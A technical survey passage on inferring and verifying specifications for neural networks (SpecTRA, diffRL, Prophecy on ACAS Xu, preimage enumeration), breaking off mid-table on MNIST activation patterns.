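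The tree's recall would be close to 100% even if its rules were poor, because every possible input falls into one of its leaves. The rules assign one class to every input, so together they are a classifier, and their precision is that classifier's accuracy. Verifying a network against all the rules therefore means checking whether it agrees with the tree on every input. On the radio task, the tree was right for 43.2% of the test signals. A network that was right for 80% of them would have to break the rules on at least 36.8% of the signals while giving the correct answer.

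It makes more sense to keep only the leaves that do well on held-out records, and Jin and colleagues suggest similar filtering. This would probably keep most leaves on intrusion detection, where precision was 98.4%.

They also trained a small throughput predictor, with layers of 4, 10, 5 and 1 neurons, on the same dataset and checked it against the rules. The verifier found an input with four rising measurements for which the network predicted a sharp drop. An engineer would probably call this a fault without needing a mined rule. Checking the expert's principle about rising values might also have exposed it.

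### SpecTRA: rules from older algorithms

Recorded outcomes show what the throughput was, but not which bitrate Pensieve should have chosen. To judge such choices, Chaudhary and colleagues use the algorithms that these networks are meant to replace. Engineers wrote these *reference algorithms* from their understanding of the task, and the algorithms have been used long enough to earn some trust. The team hypothesizes that a network is more trustworthy if it stays within the references' range of choices. Their method, SpecTRA, needs only logs of the references' decisions, not their source code.

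For video, the references are a buffer-based algorithm, which chooses mainly by how much video is in store, and model predictive control (MPC), which plans a few chunks ahead using a forecast of the connection. SpecTRA describes each situation by four numbers: the buffer level and the last three download times. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It cuts the range of each number into 100 equal parts, which gives 100⁴ small cells, and keeps those where the logs contain enough decisions by both references.
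2. For each cell X, it collects every bitrate that either reference chose there, Y(X) = R₁(X) ∪ R₂(X). It keeps the cell only if Y(X) leaves out at least one of the six bitrates.
3. It goes through the possible sets of permitted bitrates, from small to large, and groups neighbouring cells whose choices all lie within the set. The grouping uses DBSCAN, a standard algorithm that finds dense clusters and ignores stray points.
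4. It draws the smallest box around each cluster. The box is the precondition, and all the bitrates that occur in the cluster form the postcondition.

The references therefore don't have to agree, as long as there is an option that they both avoid. SpecTRA tries to cover as many of the kept cells as possible with boxes. It keeps the total volume of the boxes small because a box also includes cells for which there is no evidence. SpecTRA takes less than 30 seconds.

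For Pensieve this produced 30 rules. One of them, with the buffer level B and the latest download times D₁, D₂ and D₃ in seconds, is

if 4.0 ≤ B ≤ 5.0, 2.8 ≤ D₁ ≤ 6.6, 2.8 ≤ D₂ ≤ 6.6 and 5.4 ≤ D₃ ≤ 9.2, then F(x) ∈ {300, 750}.

Under this rule, the network should pick one of the two lowest bitrates when only about one chunk is buffered and recent chunks have taken roughly three to nine seconds to arrive. This is sensible because the next chunk could easily arrive after the buffer has run out. The rule is also more fine-grained than the hand-written ones, which deal with extreme cases and concern only the lowest or highest bitrate.

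Most of the other rules are looser. Nine of the thirty exclude only one bitrate out of six. Some look odd in isolation, such as one that permits 300, 750 and 2,850 but neither of the two bitrates in between. They make more sense together, because a network has to satisfy all the rules that apply, and overlapping rules exclude different bitrates. But all thirty rules permit 750, so a controller that always chose 750 would satisfy them all, although it would give viewers with fast connections a needlessly poor picture.

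### How the networks did against the rules

Chaudhary and colleagues score the rules by their joint support among logged moments and by *confidence*, the share of the covered moments in which the controller obeyed every rule that applied. Confidence is the same measure as AutoSpec's precision. They also gave the 30 rules to the verifier α,β-CROWN, with ten minutes for each, to check three versions of Pensieve:

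| Controller | Support (test logs) | Confidence | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer-based | 96% | 100% | – | – | – |
| MPC | 59% | 87% | – | – | – |
| Pensieve, small | 13% | 99% | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Pensieve, medium | 26% | 97% | 2 | 22 | 6 |
| Pensieve, large | 21% | 98% | 1 | 28 | 1 |

The hand-written rules of Eliyahu and colleagues covered only 1% of the buffer-based algorithm's moments and 7% of MPC's. The comparison is not quite fair, because those rules concern sequences of decisions and Chaudhary and colleagues had to convert them to rules about single decisions. Low coverage isn't necessarily a defect either, since a rule for emergencies should rarely apply.

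The mined rules also cover far fewer of the situations Pensieve encounters than of those the reference algorithms encounter. A video controller's choices affect its future inputs, since a cautious choice leaves a fuller buffer. Pensieve therefore spends much of its time in situations that the reference algorithms seldom reach, where rules mined from their logs rarely apply.

In the logs, all three versions of Pensieve followed the rules more closely than MPC, one of the two algorithms the rules came from, yet the verifier refuted most of the rules. These results can both be right because a single counterexample anywhere in a box refutes a rule, however rarely that situation occurs in use. Some counterexamples may also be impossible, because the rules mention only four of Pensieve's inputs and Chaudhary and colleagues let each of the others vary over its whole observed range. For example,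 the measured throughput of a chunk is its size divided by its download time, but the query does not enforce this relation, so a verifier can combine a slow download of a small chunk with a high throughput.

The paper gives two examples of the failures, both found by a separate search. In one, the buffer holds a single chunk and a recent download was slow, but the large network picks the highest bitrate when the buffer-based algorithm would pick the lowest. This looks like a real fault that would probably freeze the video. But the paper prints only the four values that the rules mention, so a reader can't check whether the rest of the input is plausible.

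For congestion control, the references are BBR and Cubic, two algorithms built into operating systems. SpecTRA found one rule, which applies when the last four values of three measurements of delay and loss all fall within given ranges, and requires the sending rate to change. BBR and Cubic broke this rule in about a fifth of the test moments it covered. Aurora never broke it, which is unsurprising because its output is a real number and is almost never exactly zero.

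No useful version of Aurora could satisfy the rule as written. Aurora's output changes continuously with its inputs, so if it speeds up at one point in the box and slows down at another, its output must be zero somewhere on the line between them, which also lies in the box. The rule can therefore hold only if Aurora speeds up everywhere in the box or slows down everywhere in it, and the box contains at least 96% of the moments in Aurora's logs. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on all three versions of Aurora. A better rule would have required a change of some minimum size or stated the direction.

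### What each method treats as the authority

Whether a network should obey a mined rule depends on how trustworthy the rule's source is. AutoSpec takes its rules from recorded outcomes, while SpecTRA takes them from older algorithms, which reflect the judgement of the people who wrote them.

Unrepresentative records are the main danger for AutoSpec. If a base station's logs contain no traffic from a crowded stadium, the tree still produces a rule for such traffic, because its leaves cover every possible input. A leaf for measurements above 50 has no upper limit, even if all its records lie between 50 and 60. Held-out records from the same logs can't reveal the problem. SpecTRA reduces this risk by making no rule where the reference algorithms made too few decisions, although its boxes also enclose some cells without evidence.

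SpecTRA's rules can inherit flaws from the reference algorithms in two ways. Because the rules permit everything that either algorithm did, they permit its poor choices too. They also forbid a good option if both algorithms avoid it. Using more reference algorithms would help with the second problem but worsen the first. As Chaudhary and colleagues note, it would also leave fewer cells in which any option is excluded.

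The second problem also affects networks that are better than the references. One of the thirty rules excludes the highest bitrate whenever the buffer holds between 4 and 14.8 seconds of video and each of the last three downloads took between 0.2 and 11.8 seconds. Suppose the buffer holds 14 seconds and each download took 0.2 seconds. Even at the lowest bitrate, each chunk contained 1.2 megabits, so the connection carries at least 6 megabits per second. A chunk at the highest bitrate contains 17.2 megabits and would arrive within 2.9 seconds, before four seconds of video have played. A network that chose it would break the rule, even though the choice seems right.

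When a network's choice conflicts with a rule, engineers could simulate both the network's choice and the rule's from the same situation and compare picture quality and freezes. If the network's choice does better, they should drop or narrow the rule. Chaudhary and colleagues allow for this when they call their rules "guidance rather than strict requirements". On that reading, engineers would need to examine each of the 28 refuted rules for the large version of Pensieve before concluding that the network is at fault.

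The network's own past decisions are a third possible source of rules, but they would be a worse one than the other two. Pensieve systematically avoided two of its six bitrates, 1,200 and 2,850. According to Chaudhary and colleagues, other researchers noticed this and improved its performance by restoring both. Rules mined from Pensieve's logs would have forbidden these bitrates, so the improved network would have violated them.

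### Comparing two decisions

An engineer who doesn't know the best bitrate may still know how it should change. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, build on this. They observe that AutoSpec relies on labelled answers, which reinforcement learning doesn't provide. Their tool, diffRL, checks properties of the form

for all x in the operating range and all shifts s within set limits: f(F(x), F(x + s)) ≤ d,

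where f measures the change in the decision and d is the tolerated amount. For Pensieve, one property is that a higher measured throughput, with everything else the same, must not lower the chosen bitrate by more than d steps. This is the full version of monotonicity that the bearing benchmark could not express, because x is no longer a recorded point.

diffRL makes two copies of the network, one with input x and the other with x + s. Pensieve chooses the bitrate with the highest score, which is awkward for verifiers to handle when that bitrate isn't known in advance. diffRL therefore checks each forbidden pair of choices separately. With six bitrates and no tolerance, there are 15 pairs in which the second choice is lower than the first, and the property holds if a verifier shows that all 15 are impossible. The method uses no approximation, so one possible pair is enough to refute the property.

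These properties rest on an engineer's knowledge of which direction a decision should change, which can also be wrong in particular cases. For example, a network might reasonably ignore a single dip in bandwidth after a long rise, so Zangooei and colleagues exclude such histories from the precondition. Their framework can also compare a network directly with a trusted baseline and find inputs where the two decide very differently. This would serve much the same purpose as SpecTRA without first compressing the baseline into boxes, but the verifier would need the baseline as a formula, while SpecTRA needs only logs.

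### Specifications written by language models

Language models can also produce rules without an expert writing each one. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) describes SpecVerify, which uses models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet to translate requirements in ordinary language into properties that a verifier can check. SpecVerify deals with conventional software, and its properties are still based on requirements that people wrote. For Pensieve, an engineer could have a model translate "avoid freezes when the buffer is low", but someone would still have to decide what counts as low.

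Checking the translation is difficult. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that most studies judge a specification by whether a given program satisfies it. A specification that permits everything passes this test, just as an unlimited output range would pass in AutoSpec. CLEVER, a 2025 benchmark, instead requires a proof that the model's specification is equivalent to a reference specification. Success rates on it were very low, partly because such proofs are hard to write. Better provers could remove that obstacle, but the test would still need a correct reference specification, which nobody has for a bitrate controller.

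## Rules read from neuron activations in an aircraft collision-avoidance network

The rules mined for video streaming and congestion control involve only a network's inputs and outputs. Rules can also come from the hidden neurons. Their on/off states sort the inputs into groups, and the network applies a single linear formula to each group, as in the three cases of the small network G. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) infer properties from these states in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* and try the method on a network that helps drones avoid other aircraft.

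### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is the drone version of a family of collision-avoidance systems from the US Federal Aviation Administration. It uses seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction to it, its heading relative to the drone's, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. An experimental implementation uses 45 neural networks, one for each combination of nine time values and five previous advisories, so each network takes the remaining five quantities as input. Each network scores five possible advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

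Each of the 45 networks has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a verifier of the same name and tested it on these networks, which have been a standard test case since. Gopinath and colleagues used one of the networks and 384,221 inputs with known labels.

### Activation patterns and the regions they describe

An *activation pattern* lists some neurons as on and some as off, and leaves the rest free. An input satisfies the pattern if it puts every listed neuron in its listed state. The pattern is a precondition on internal values, and the usual postcondition is that the network picks a certain class. Gopinath and colleagues compare patterns to paths through an ordinary program, where each "if" sends execution one way or the other.

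They look for two kinds of property. Whenever the pattern for an *input property* lists a neuron, it also lists every neuron that feeds into that neuron. The pattern for a *layer property* lists neurons in one hidden layer and places no constraint on neurons in earlier layers.

The pattern of an input property always describes a convex region, which means that the straight line between any two inputs in the region stays inside it. Each first-layer neuron computes a sum that is linear in the inputs. The neuron is on if the sum is positive and off if it is at most zero, so each listed neuron restricts the inputs to one side of a flat surface. Once the first-layer states are fixed, each neuron in that layer outputs either zero or its linear sum. The second-layer sums are then also linear in the inputs, and the same argument applies to every later layer. The inputs that satisfy all these restrictions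 form a convex region.

A layer property places no conditions on neurons in earlier layers, so its region is a union of convex pieces, one for each combination of those neurons' on/off states. In ACAS Xu, 200 neurons come before the fifth layer, which allows up to 2²⁰⁰ pieces, although most combinations never occur.

The example network of Gopinath and colleagues has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons and two output scores. With letters for the neurons, it computes

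a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b), d = ReLU(−0.5a + 0.1b)

y₁ = c − d, y₂ = d − c

and picks class 1 if y₁ > y₂. Take the pattern "a on, b off". Neuron a is on when x₁ − x₂ > 0, and b is off when x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. With b at zero, the sum in c is 0.5(x₁ − x₂), which is positive, and the sum in d is the negative of that, so d is off. The scores are therefore y₁ = 0.5(x₁ − x₂) and y₂ = −0.5(x₁ − x₂), and class 1 wins. This proves the input property

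if x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then class 1.

The pattern "c on, d off" is a layer property for the same class, because it makes y₁ positive and y₂ negative. Neuron c is on when b < 2.5a, which can happen in two ways. If b is off, the inputs form the region above. If a and b are both on, they satisfy x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₂ < 3x₁/7. The layer property covers both (0, −1) and (1, 0), where the network applies different linear formulas.

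In this small network, the two pieces join into one wedge, but in a large network they can lie far apart. Together they contain every input the network assigns to class 1, since y₁ can exceed y₂ only if c is on, which makes the rule less interesting than it looks. Gopinath and colleagues warn that a layer property too close to the output may cover every input the network assigns to the class, and so merely restate the prediction.

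Input properties are easy to describe and to pass to a linear-programming solver, but they tend to have little support. In a handwritten-digit network with ten layers of ten neurons, one input property that fixes all 100 neurons covers a single image of a 9, while a layer property that fixes six neurons in the seventh layer covers 5,145 images of a 6.

### Relaxing the pattern of a single input

To find an input property, Gopinath and colleagues start from one input and the state of every neuron when the network processes it. They then free as many neurons as possible:

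1. Ask a verifier whether the full pattern implies the class. If it doesn't, add the class condition itself to the pattern and stop. The network is linear in this region, so the result is still convex.
2. Free all neurons in the last hidden layer and ask again. Continue backwards, one layer at a time, until freeing a layer breaks the rule.
3. Restore that layer, then try to free its neurons one by one, keeping each one free if the proof still succeeds.

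This procedure needs at most one verifier call per layer plus one per neuron in the widest layer, or 56 calls for ACAS Xu. Trying all patterns would take at least 2³⁰⁰ calls. The resulting pattern is minimal, meaning that the rule fails if any other neuron is freed, but a different pattern might be shorter.

In the example network, the input (1, −1) gives the pattern "a on, b off, c on, d off". The rule still holds when the method drops the conditions on c and d. Dropping those on a and b as well leaves no conditions, so the method restores both and tries dropping each separately. Without the condition on a, the rule fails at (−1, 0), where all four neurons are off and the scores tie at zero. Without the condition on b, it fails at (4, 3), which belongs to class 2. The method therefore ends with "a on, b off".

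Recent work on explaining single predictions again starts from one input. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) uses Craig interpolation to derive a region around an input. A solver first proves that this exact input cannot receive any other class. An algorithm then extracts from the proof a weaker condition on the inputs that still rules out the other classes. The region need not be a box, so it can express relations between input variables. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) makes this practical for deeper networks by fixing some neurons in the state they have at the chosen input and steering the solver towards that state for others. Fixing more neurons makes the proof faster but may shrink the region. The explanations are provably correct but large and complex, so people need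 further tools to understand them.

### Learning patterns from recorded activations

Relaxation takes a lot of computation because it calls the verifier at every step. The alternative is to run the network on many inputs, record which neurons in one layer are on, and fit a decision tree that predicts the network's output from these neuron states. AutoSpec used trees in much the same way, but split on inputs instead of neurons. Each path to a leaf in the neuron tree is an activation pattern. Gopinath and colleagues keep only the *pure* leaves, where all recorded inputs have the same outcome, so every rule they keep is at least a likely property. They sort the rules by support and pass them to the verifier, calling it only once per rule if the proof succeeds.

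They illustrate this with five inputs to the example network:

| Input | a | b | Class 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (0, 1) | off | on | no |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |

Their tree tests both neurons and yields the rule "a on, b off", with a support of two. A tree that tested b first could stop at the shorter rule "b off", which also fits all five inputs but has a counterexample at (−1, 0).

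When the verifier finds a counterexample, the method narrows the pattern by adding the state of every neuron in the layer that has the same state on all supporting inputs. For "b off", neuron a is on for both supporting inputs, so this step adds "a on" and the proof succeeds. If the proof still fails, the method fixes every neuron in the layer to its state on one supporting input, and if that fails too, it discards the pattern.

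The narrowing step does not reduce the recorded support, because all supporting inputs already satisfy the added conditions. But it makes the pattern longer and may exclude new inputs that the tree's original rule would have covered.

### What the ACAS Xu rules cover

Learning the trees took 45 seconds per layer. The text of the 2019 paper reports 25 layer patterns, but according to its table, 25 is the number of combinations of a layer and an advisory, and each combination has between 734 and 3,923 patterns. The total is about 45,000 patterns for one network with 300 neurons.

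The best-supported pattern is in the fifth layer, for "clear of conflict", which means the drone has nothing to do. It covers 109,417 recorded inputs (109,147 in the table), or 28% of the data. A few patterns describe much of the "clear of conflict" case, but the turn advisories are split among many small patterns. In the same layer, the 776 patterns for "weak left" cover 3,742 inputs in total, fewer than five each on average, and the 1,590 patterns for "strong right" average about 15.

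Gopinath and colleagues describe the proof of one layer property, based on the "clear of conflict" pattern. The proof took two rounds of narrowing and less than five minutes. They also used the states of all earlier neurons, for some of the inputs behind this pattern, to split the layer property into separate input properties. They proved 3,600 of these, averaging one minute each.

The 3,600 properties cover 5,532 recorded inputs, only 5% of the layer pattern's support. Each property also covers infinitely many unrecorded inputs, but on average only about 1.5 recorded ones. About 60 hours of verification therefore covered only a small part of one advisory.

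A pilot can't interpret a pattern over several layers, so Gopinath and colleagues also compute a box inside the region of each input property. They use a linear-programming solver to make the input ranges as wide as possible while keeping the whole box in the region. For the example rule, one such box has x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between −3 and −1.1. Every corner satisfies both inequalities, so every point in the box does too.

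One of the ACAS Xu boxes leads to "clear of conflict" when the intruder is 31,900 to 37,976 feet away, at an angle of 1.684 to 2.5133 radians from the drone's heading (to one side and behind), and has a relative heading of −2.83 radians. The rule also requires the intruder to be flying at 300 feet per second and the drone at 414.3 to 506.86 feet per second. An expert can assess this rule without knowing about neurons.

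For another rule, the team started from a recorded input and dropped as many of its values as possible while a layer property still held. The resulting rule is that if the intruder is 48,608 feet away at an angle of −3.14, with a relative heading of −2.83, the network advises "clear of conflict" whatever the two speeds are. This advice makes sense because the intruder is eight nautical miles directly behind the drone and flying in almost the opposite direction. Domain experts confirmed that the rule was valid and new.

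Such confirmations are the study's best evidence that patterns can lead to rules people recognise. However, the confirmed rules cover very little of the input space, since the rule about speeds fixes the other three inputs at exact values and the box fixes two. Expert approval also doesn't mean that a rule has been proved. Gopinath and colleagues drew some of their boxes from well-supported patterns that Reluplex could not prove or refute in 12 hours.

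A proven rule can still describe wrong behavior. In the digit network, the same method found a region around an image of a 1 that the network mistakes for a 2. Every image in the corresponding box gets the same wrong label. Such a rule is useful for finding the cause of an error and for retraining, but it doesn't belong in a specification.

### Patterns as a step in proving a requirement

Inferred patterns can also help to prove a property that came from somewhere else. Suppose engineers require that all inputs in a region A lead to an output in B. If a layer pattern σ implies B, it is enough to prove separately that

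A implies σ, and σ implies B.

The proof that A implies σ needs only the part of the network up to σ's layer. There is no need to judge whether σ is desirable or work out what it means, because σ only links A and B, which come from the requirement. This is probably the safest use of an inferred property, since a bad choice of σ makes the proof fail and cannot make a false requirement look true.

Gopinath and colleagues tried this on three properties that others had already checked with Reluplex. All three require the output "clear of conflict" in a large input region. The third concerns a fast drone and a very slow intruder more than 55,947 feet away. For each property, they chose the layer pattern that covered the most recorded inputs in the region, which was the same fifth-layer pattern every time.

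| Property | Direct proof | With the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 2 | No result after 12 hours | 1 hour for the covered part, then parallel jobs of up to 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 3 | About 5 hours | 6 minutes for the covered part, then parallel jobs of up to 1 hour 30 minutes |

Only the first result follows the two-step scheme. All 195 recorded inputs in the region satisfied the pattern, and the verifier took five minutes to show that the pattern implies the advisory and two to show that the region implies the pattern. For the other two properties, the pattern covered only some of the recorded inputs (5,276 of 7,618 and 256 of 441), so the team split the region into the input properties behind the pattern and the rest, and ran many checks in parallel. For these two, the table gives the time of the longest job rather than the total computing time, so part of the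 speedup comes from using more processors.

The first proof also required a much longer pattern than the tree had found. The verifier could show that the pattern implies "clear of conflict" only once the pattern fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. That leaves four of the layer's 2⁵⁰ possible combinations of states, so it is hard to call the rule compact. The support of 109,417 belongs to the tree's shorter rule, which is compact but unproved. The longer rule is still useful in the proof because a single state of the fifth layer can cover many separate input regions, but a reader would learn little from it about why the network gives its advice.

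The 2019 times are out of date. In the results reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), current verifiers settle most ACAS Xu problems within seconds. Splitting a proof at a hidden layer might still save time on networks that are hard to verify today, but the 2019 results can't show that.

### Prophecy in 2025

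The method became a tool called Prophecy, part of NASA's SafeDNN project. In the talk *Understanding and Verifying Neural Networks*, Gopinath (2021) listed further uses on object detectors and networks that keep an aircraft on the centre line. Other studies have since used the tool to warn of wrong predictions during operation and to find rules for features that people can name.

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a version that automates the whole process and uses a newer verifier, Marabou. The patterns in this version can contain thresholds, such as "neuron 7 is at most 5.2", as well as on/off states. This version also tests each rule on held-out data and reports precision and recall.

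Prophecy first records the lowest and highest value of each input and of each neuron in the layer, across the recorded inputs that support a rule. The verifier searches for a counterexample only within these ranges, which may not cover every input that satisfies the rule. If it finds one or runs out of time, the tool fixes the neurons to their values for a single supporting input, and if that fails, it fixes the input as well. The last attempt always succeeds, because it only confirms what the network does on one recorded input. How much a "proved" rule guarantees therefore depends on which attempt succeeded.

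On a digit classifier, Prophecy proved a rule for the digit 5 at the first attempt, in 15 seconds. The rule has a support of 4,332 training images, and on test images its precision is 100% and its recall 78%. But it is an extreme case of a rule so close to the output that it nearly restates the prediction. It applies to the last layer, whose ten neurons are the scores of the ten digits. It requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and sets lower upper limits than that for eight of the other nine digits, so 5 must beat those eight. Only the comparison with 9, which has an upper limit of 2,664, needs a verifier.

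The task was harder one layer earlier, with 32 neurons. A rule for the digit 2 listed on/off states and covered 917 training images. The verifier showed that the network gives no input in the box a label from 4 to 9, but it timed out on 0, 1 and 3. The attempt took 20 minutes. Such a partial result can still be useful if some misclassifications are more harmful than others.

Choosing a postcondition is harder when the output is a number. For a network that predicts the noise of an aircraft wing section, Gopinath and colleagues first mined rules for inputs where the prediction was within 0.192 of the true value. A verifier can't check this for new inputs because nobody knows their true values. The team replaced the condition with a weaker one, which a wrong prediction can still meet, that the prediction stays within 0.192 of the range of outputs seen among the supporting inputs.

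#### Rules for a vision-language model

The largest model in the 2025 study is CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. The team had it sort pictures of cars and trucks by choosing the better caption, which it did correctly 98% of the time. They recorded 263,168 internal values per image at one layer, for 400 images that CLIP had sorted correctly and 97 that it had not. Prophecy needed 81 seconds to find rules for correct and incorrect decisions. Both rules were perfect on the training images, as pure leaves always are. The team did not try to prove them, and they held up poorly on test images:

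| Rule | Training support | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP is correct | 277 | 67% | 69% |
| CLIP is wrong | 21 | 36% | 8% |

The figures don't support the potential that Gopinath and colleagues see in these rules. The recall and precision values imply a test set of 100 correct and 49 incorrect decisions. The first rule's precision is 67%, the same as calling every decision correct, so it does no better than chance. The second rule flagged 11 images, four of which were errors, and a random choice of 11 would contain between three and four errors on average.

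The likely reason is that, with 263,168 values and only about 350 training images, a tree can almost always find a few thresholds that separate the two groups by coincidence. ACAS Xu, by contrast, had 50 neurons per layer and hundreds of thousands of inputs. The experiment shows that Prophecy can run quickly on a large model, but not that the rules it finds there are more than coincidence. More examples, or a smaller set of internal values chosen in advance, would make a fairer test.

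### Finding every region

All these methods find rules where there happen to be recorded inputs. For a safety property it would be better to know every input that satisfies it, or every input that violates it. Given a network F, an input region X and a set of acceptable outputs Y, the task is to find

{x in X : F(x) is in Y},

which mathematicians call the *preimage* of Y. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, call the task AllDNN-Verification. An ordinary verifier says only whether a violation exists, so it can't distinguish a network with one tiny unsafe corner from one that is unsafe almost everywhere.

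For a ReLU network, the exact set of inputs that satisfy a condition on the output is a finite list of convex regions. Each complete activation pattern that can occur gives one region in which the network is linear, and the output condition restricts that region further. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the number of such patterns grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

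This difficulty would probably remain even with better algorithms. One can translate a logical formula in n true-or-false variables into a network whose output is positive exactly when the inputs encode an assignment that makes the formula true. Finding one such input is as hard as finding one satisfying assignment. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that measuring the volume of all such inputs amounts to counting all satisfying assignments. Counting problems of this kind are *#P-hard*, and computer scientists expect no efficient algorithm for them. Listing the regions is at least as hard, since anyone with the complete list can add up the volumes. Marzari and colleagues add that no efficient deterministic algorithm can approximate the volume even within a constant factor unless P = NP.

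These results concern the worst case, and a trained network might be easier. But in practice, exact enumeration is slow even for small networks. Marzari and colleagues needed 234 minutes to establish that 79.1% of the input square was safe for a network with two inputs and two layers of 32 neurons.

#### Proved and sampled approximations

PREMAP, the tool of Zhang and colleagues, is incomplete, but its results are proven. For a box of inputs, it computes a linear formula that never exceeds the network's output. Wherever this formula is positive, the output is positive too, so those inputs form an inner region that certainly belongs to the preimage. A second linear formula, which is never below the output, gives an outer region that contains all of the preimage within the box. Like an ordinary verifier, the tool then splits boxes where the bounds are too loose. The inner region can support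 a claim that certain inputs are safe, and the outer region can show that an unsafe output never occurs in some part of the input space.

A faster method, ε-ProVe by Marzari and colleagues, samples 3,500 random points from a box. If all satisfy the property, it accepts the box as safe, and if all violate it, it marks the box as unsafe. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and continues. It guarantees with 99.9% confidence that violations fill at most 0.5% of each accepted box. On one ACAS Xu network, ε-ProVe found 2,462 boxes in 27 seconds, together covering 97.5% of a property's input region. A plain test with a million random points put the safe share at 99.3%, but such a test doesn't show where the safe inputs are.

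Lists of thousands of boxes are not much use to a person. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with RF-ProVe, which fits many shallow decision trees to sampled inputs and takes its boxes from their pure leaves. A leaf can look pure by luck, so RF-ProVe draws fresh samples from each box and discards the box if any of them violates the property. By the same calculation as for the random tests of G, 1,379 samples without a violation show with 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of a box satisfies the property. On a task in which an aircraft rejoins a formation, leaving out this check raised the share of inputs in the boxes that violate the property from 0.3% to 3.4%. Prophecy's rules also come from pure leaves, so they would benefit from the same check wherever new inputs are easy to generate.

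They compared four methods on nine networks from VCAS, a related collision-avoidance system that advises aircraft to climb or descend. The task was to find the inputs for which the network prefers a given advisory. The averages were:

| Method | Regions | Share of preimage found | Wrong inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 131 | 100% | None | 6,352 s |
| PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | None | 12.8 s |
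| ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |

PREMAP looks like the best choice for networks of this size, because 13 seconds is a short time to wait for regions without any wrong inputs. For larger networks, the balance shifts toward RF-ProVe. On the formation task, PREMAP reached 79% coverage with 1,002 regions in 11 minutes, while RF-ProVe reached 90% with 136 boxes in about one minute.

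An error rate of even 0.5% can matter, though. The small network G broke its conjectured error limit on 0.07% of the input square. A sampling method with these settings could accept the whole square as safe and still meet its guarantee, and with 1,379 samples it would accept the square more than a third of the time. For collision avoidance, the sampled boxes are better suited to finding weak spots than to certifying that there are none.

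Volume also differs from support. A region that fills 90% of the input space may contain few of the situations a drone meets. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) therefore weights regions by the probability of their inputs. It splits the input space into regions that a verifier has proved safe, regions it has proved unsafe, and an undecided remainder. If the safe regions have a total probability of 95% and the unsafe ones 2%, the network is safe with a probability between 95% and 98%. The splitting continues until this interval is narrow enough. The result depends on the input probabilities, which for encounters between aircraft are themselves estimated from data.

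*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses approximate enumeration to find regions where a network still violates its safety conditions, then draws training examples from them. Rough regions are good enough for training because the method checks each example exactly before using it, so a region that is slightly too large only wastes some samples. Missing a region is worse because it leaves violations in the network.

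## Activation patterns as specifications for image classifiers

The ACAS Xu rules split the advice of one small network into tens of thousands of activation patterns, most of which cover only a few recorded inputs. Geng and colleagues, who found that neighbourhoods of training images cover none of MNIST's test images, look instead for a single pattern per class, spread over all hidden layers, that most images of the class share. If a verifier proves that the network assigns the class to every input with this pattern, the pattern can serve as a specification of the class, without anyone having to describe a digit such as 1 in terms of pixels.

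### Mining a pattern for a class

The mining algorithm runs the network on all training images with a given label and counts, for each hidden neuron, the share of images that switch it on. A threshold δ between 0.5 and 1 then decides how the neuron enters the pattern:

- If the share is at least δ, the pattern lists the neuron as on.
- If the share is at most 1 − δ, the pattern lists it as off.
- Otherwise the pattern leaves it free.

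Geng and colleagues illustrate this with a network of six neurons that sorts 20 points in a plane into two classes, green and red. The ten red points produce three combinations of states:

| Red points | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | n₄ | n₅ | n₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | on | on | off | off | on | off |
| 2 | off | on | off | off | on | off |
| 1 | on | on | off | off | on | on |
| *Share on* | 80% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10% |

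At δ = 1.00, the pattern requires n₂ and n₅ to be on and n₃ and n₄ to be off, and all ten points match it. Lowering δ to 0.90 adds the requirement that n₆ be off, which excludes one point. Lowering it to 0.80 also requires n₁ to be on, and only seven points match. A lower δ gives a longer and stricter pattern, although the paper calls δ a "relaxing factor".

The last step also shows that the algorithm can fail to satisfy the definition it is meant to satisfy. The definition requires at least a share δ of the class to follow the whole pattern, but at δ = 0.80 only 70% of the red points do. This happens because the algorithm checks each neuron separately, and different points can break the pattern at different neurons. Geng and colleagues describe the method as approximate.

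All ten green points switch n₄ on and n₅ off, so no input can follow both classes' patterns. (The paper prints the red pattern with these two neurons reversed, which must be a misprint, because it contradicts the states listed beside it.)

### The trade-off on handwritten digits

For MNIST, Geng and colleagues mined patterns from the training images and counted how many of the 10,000 test images follow them. The last two columns below add up these counts for all ten digits.

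| δ | Zeros that follow the pattern for 0 (of 980) | Other digits that follow it | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
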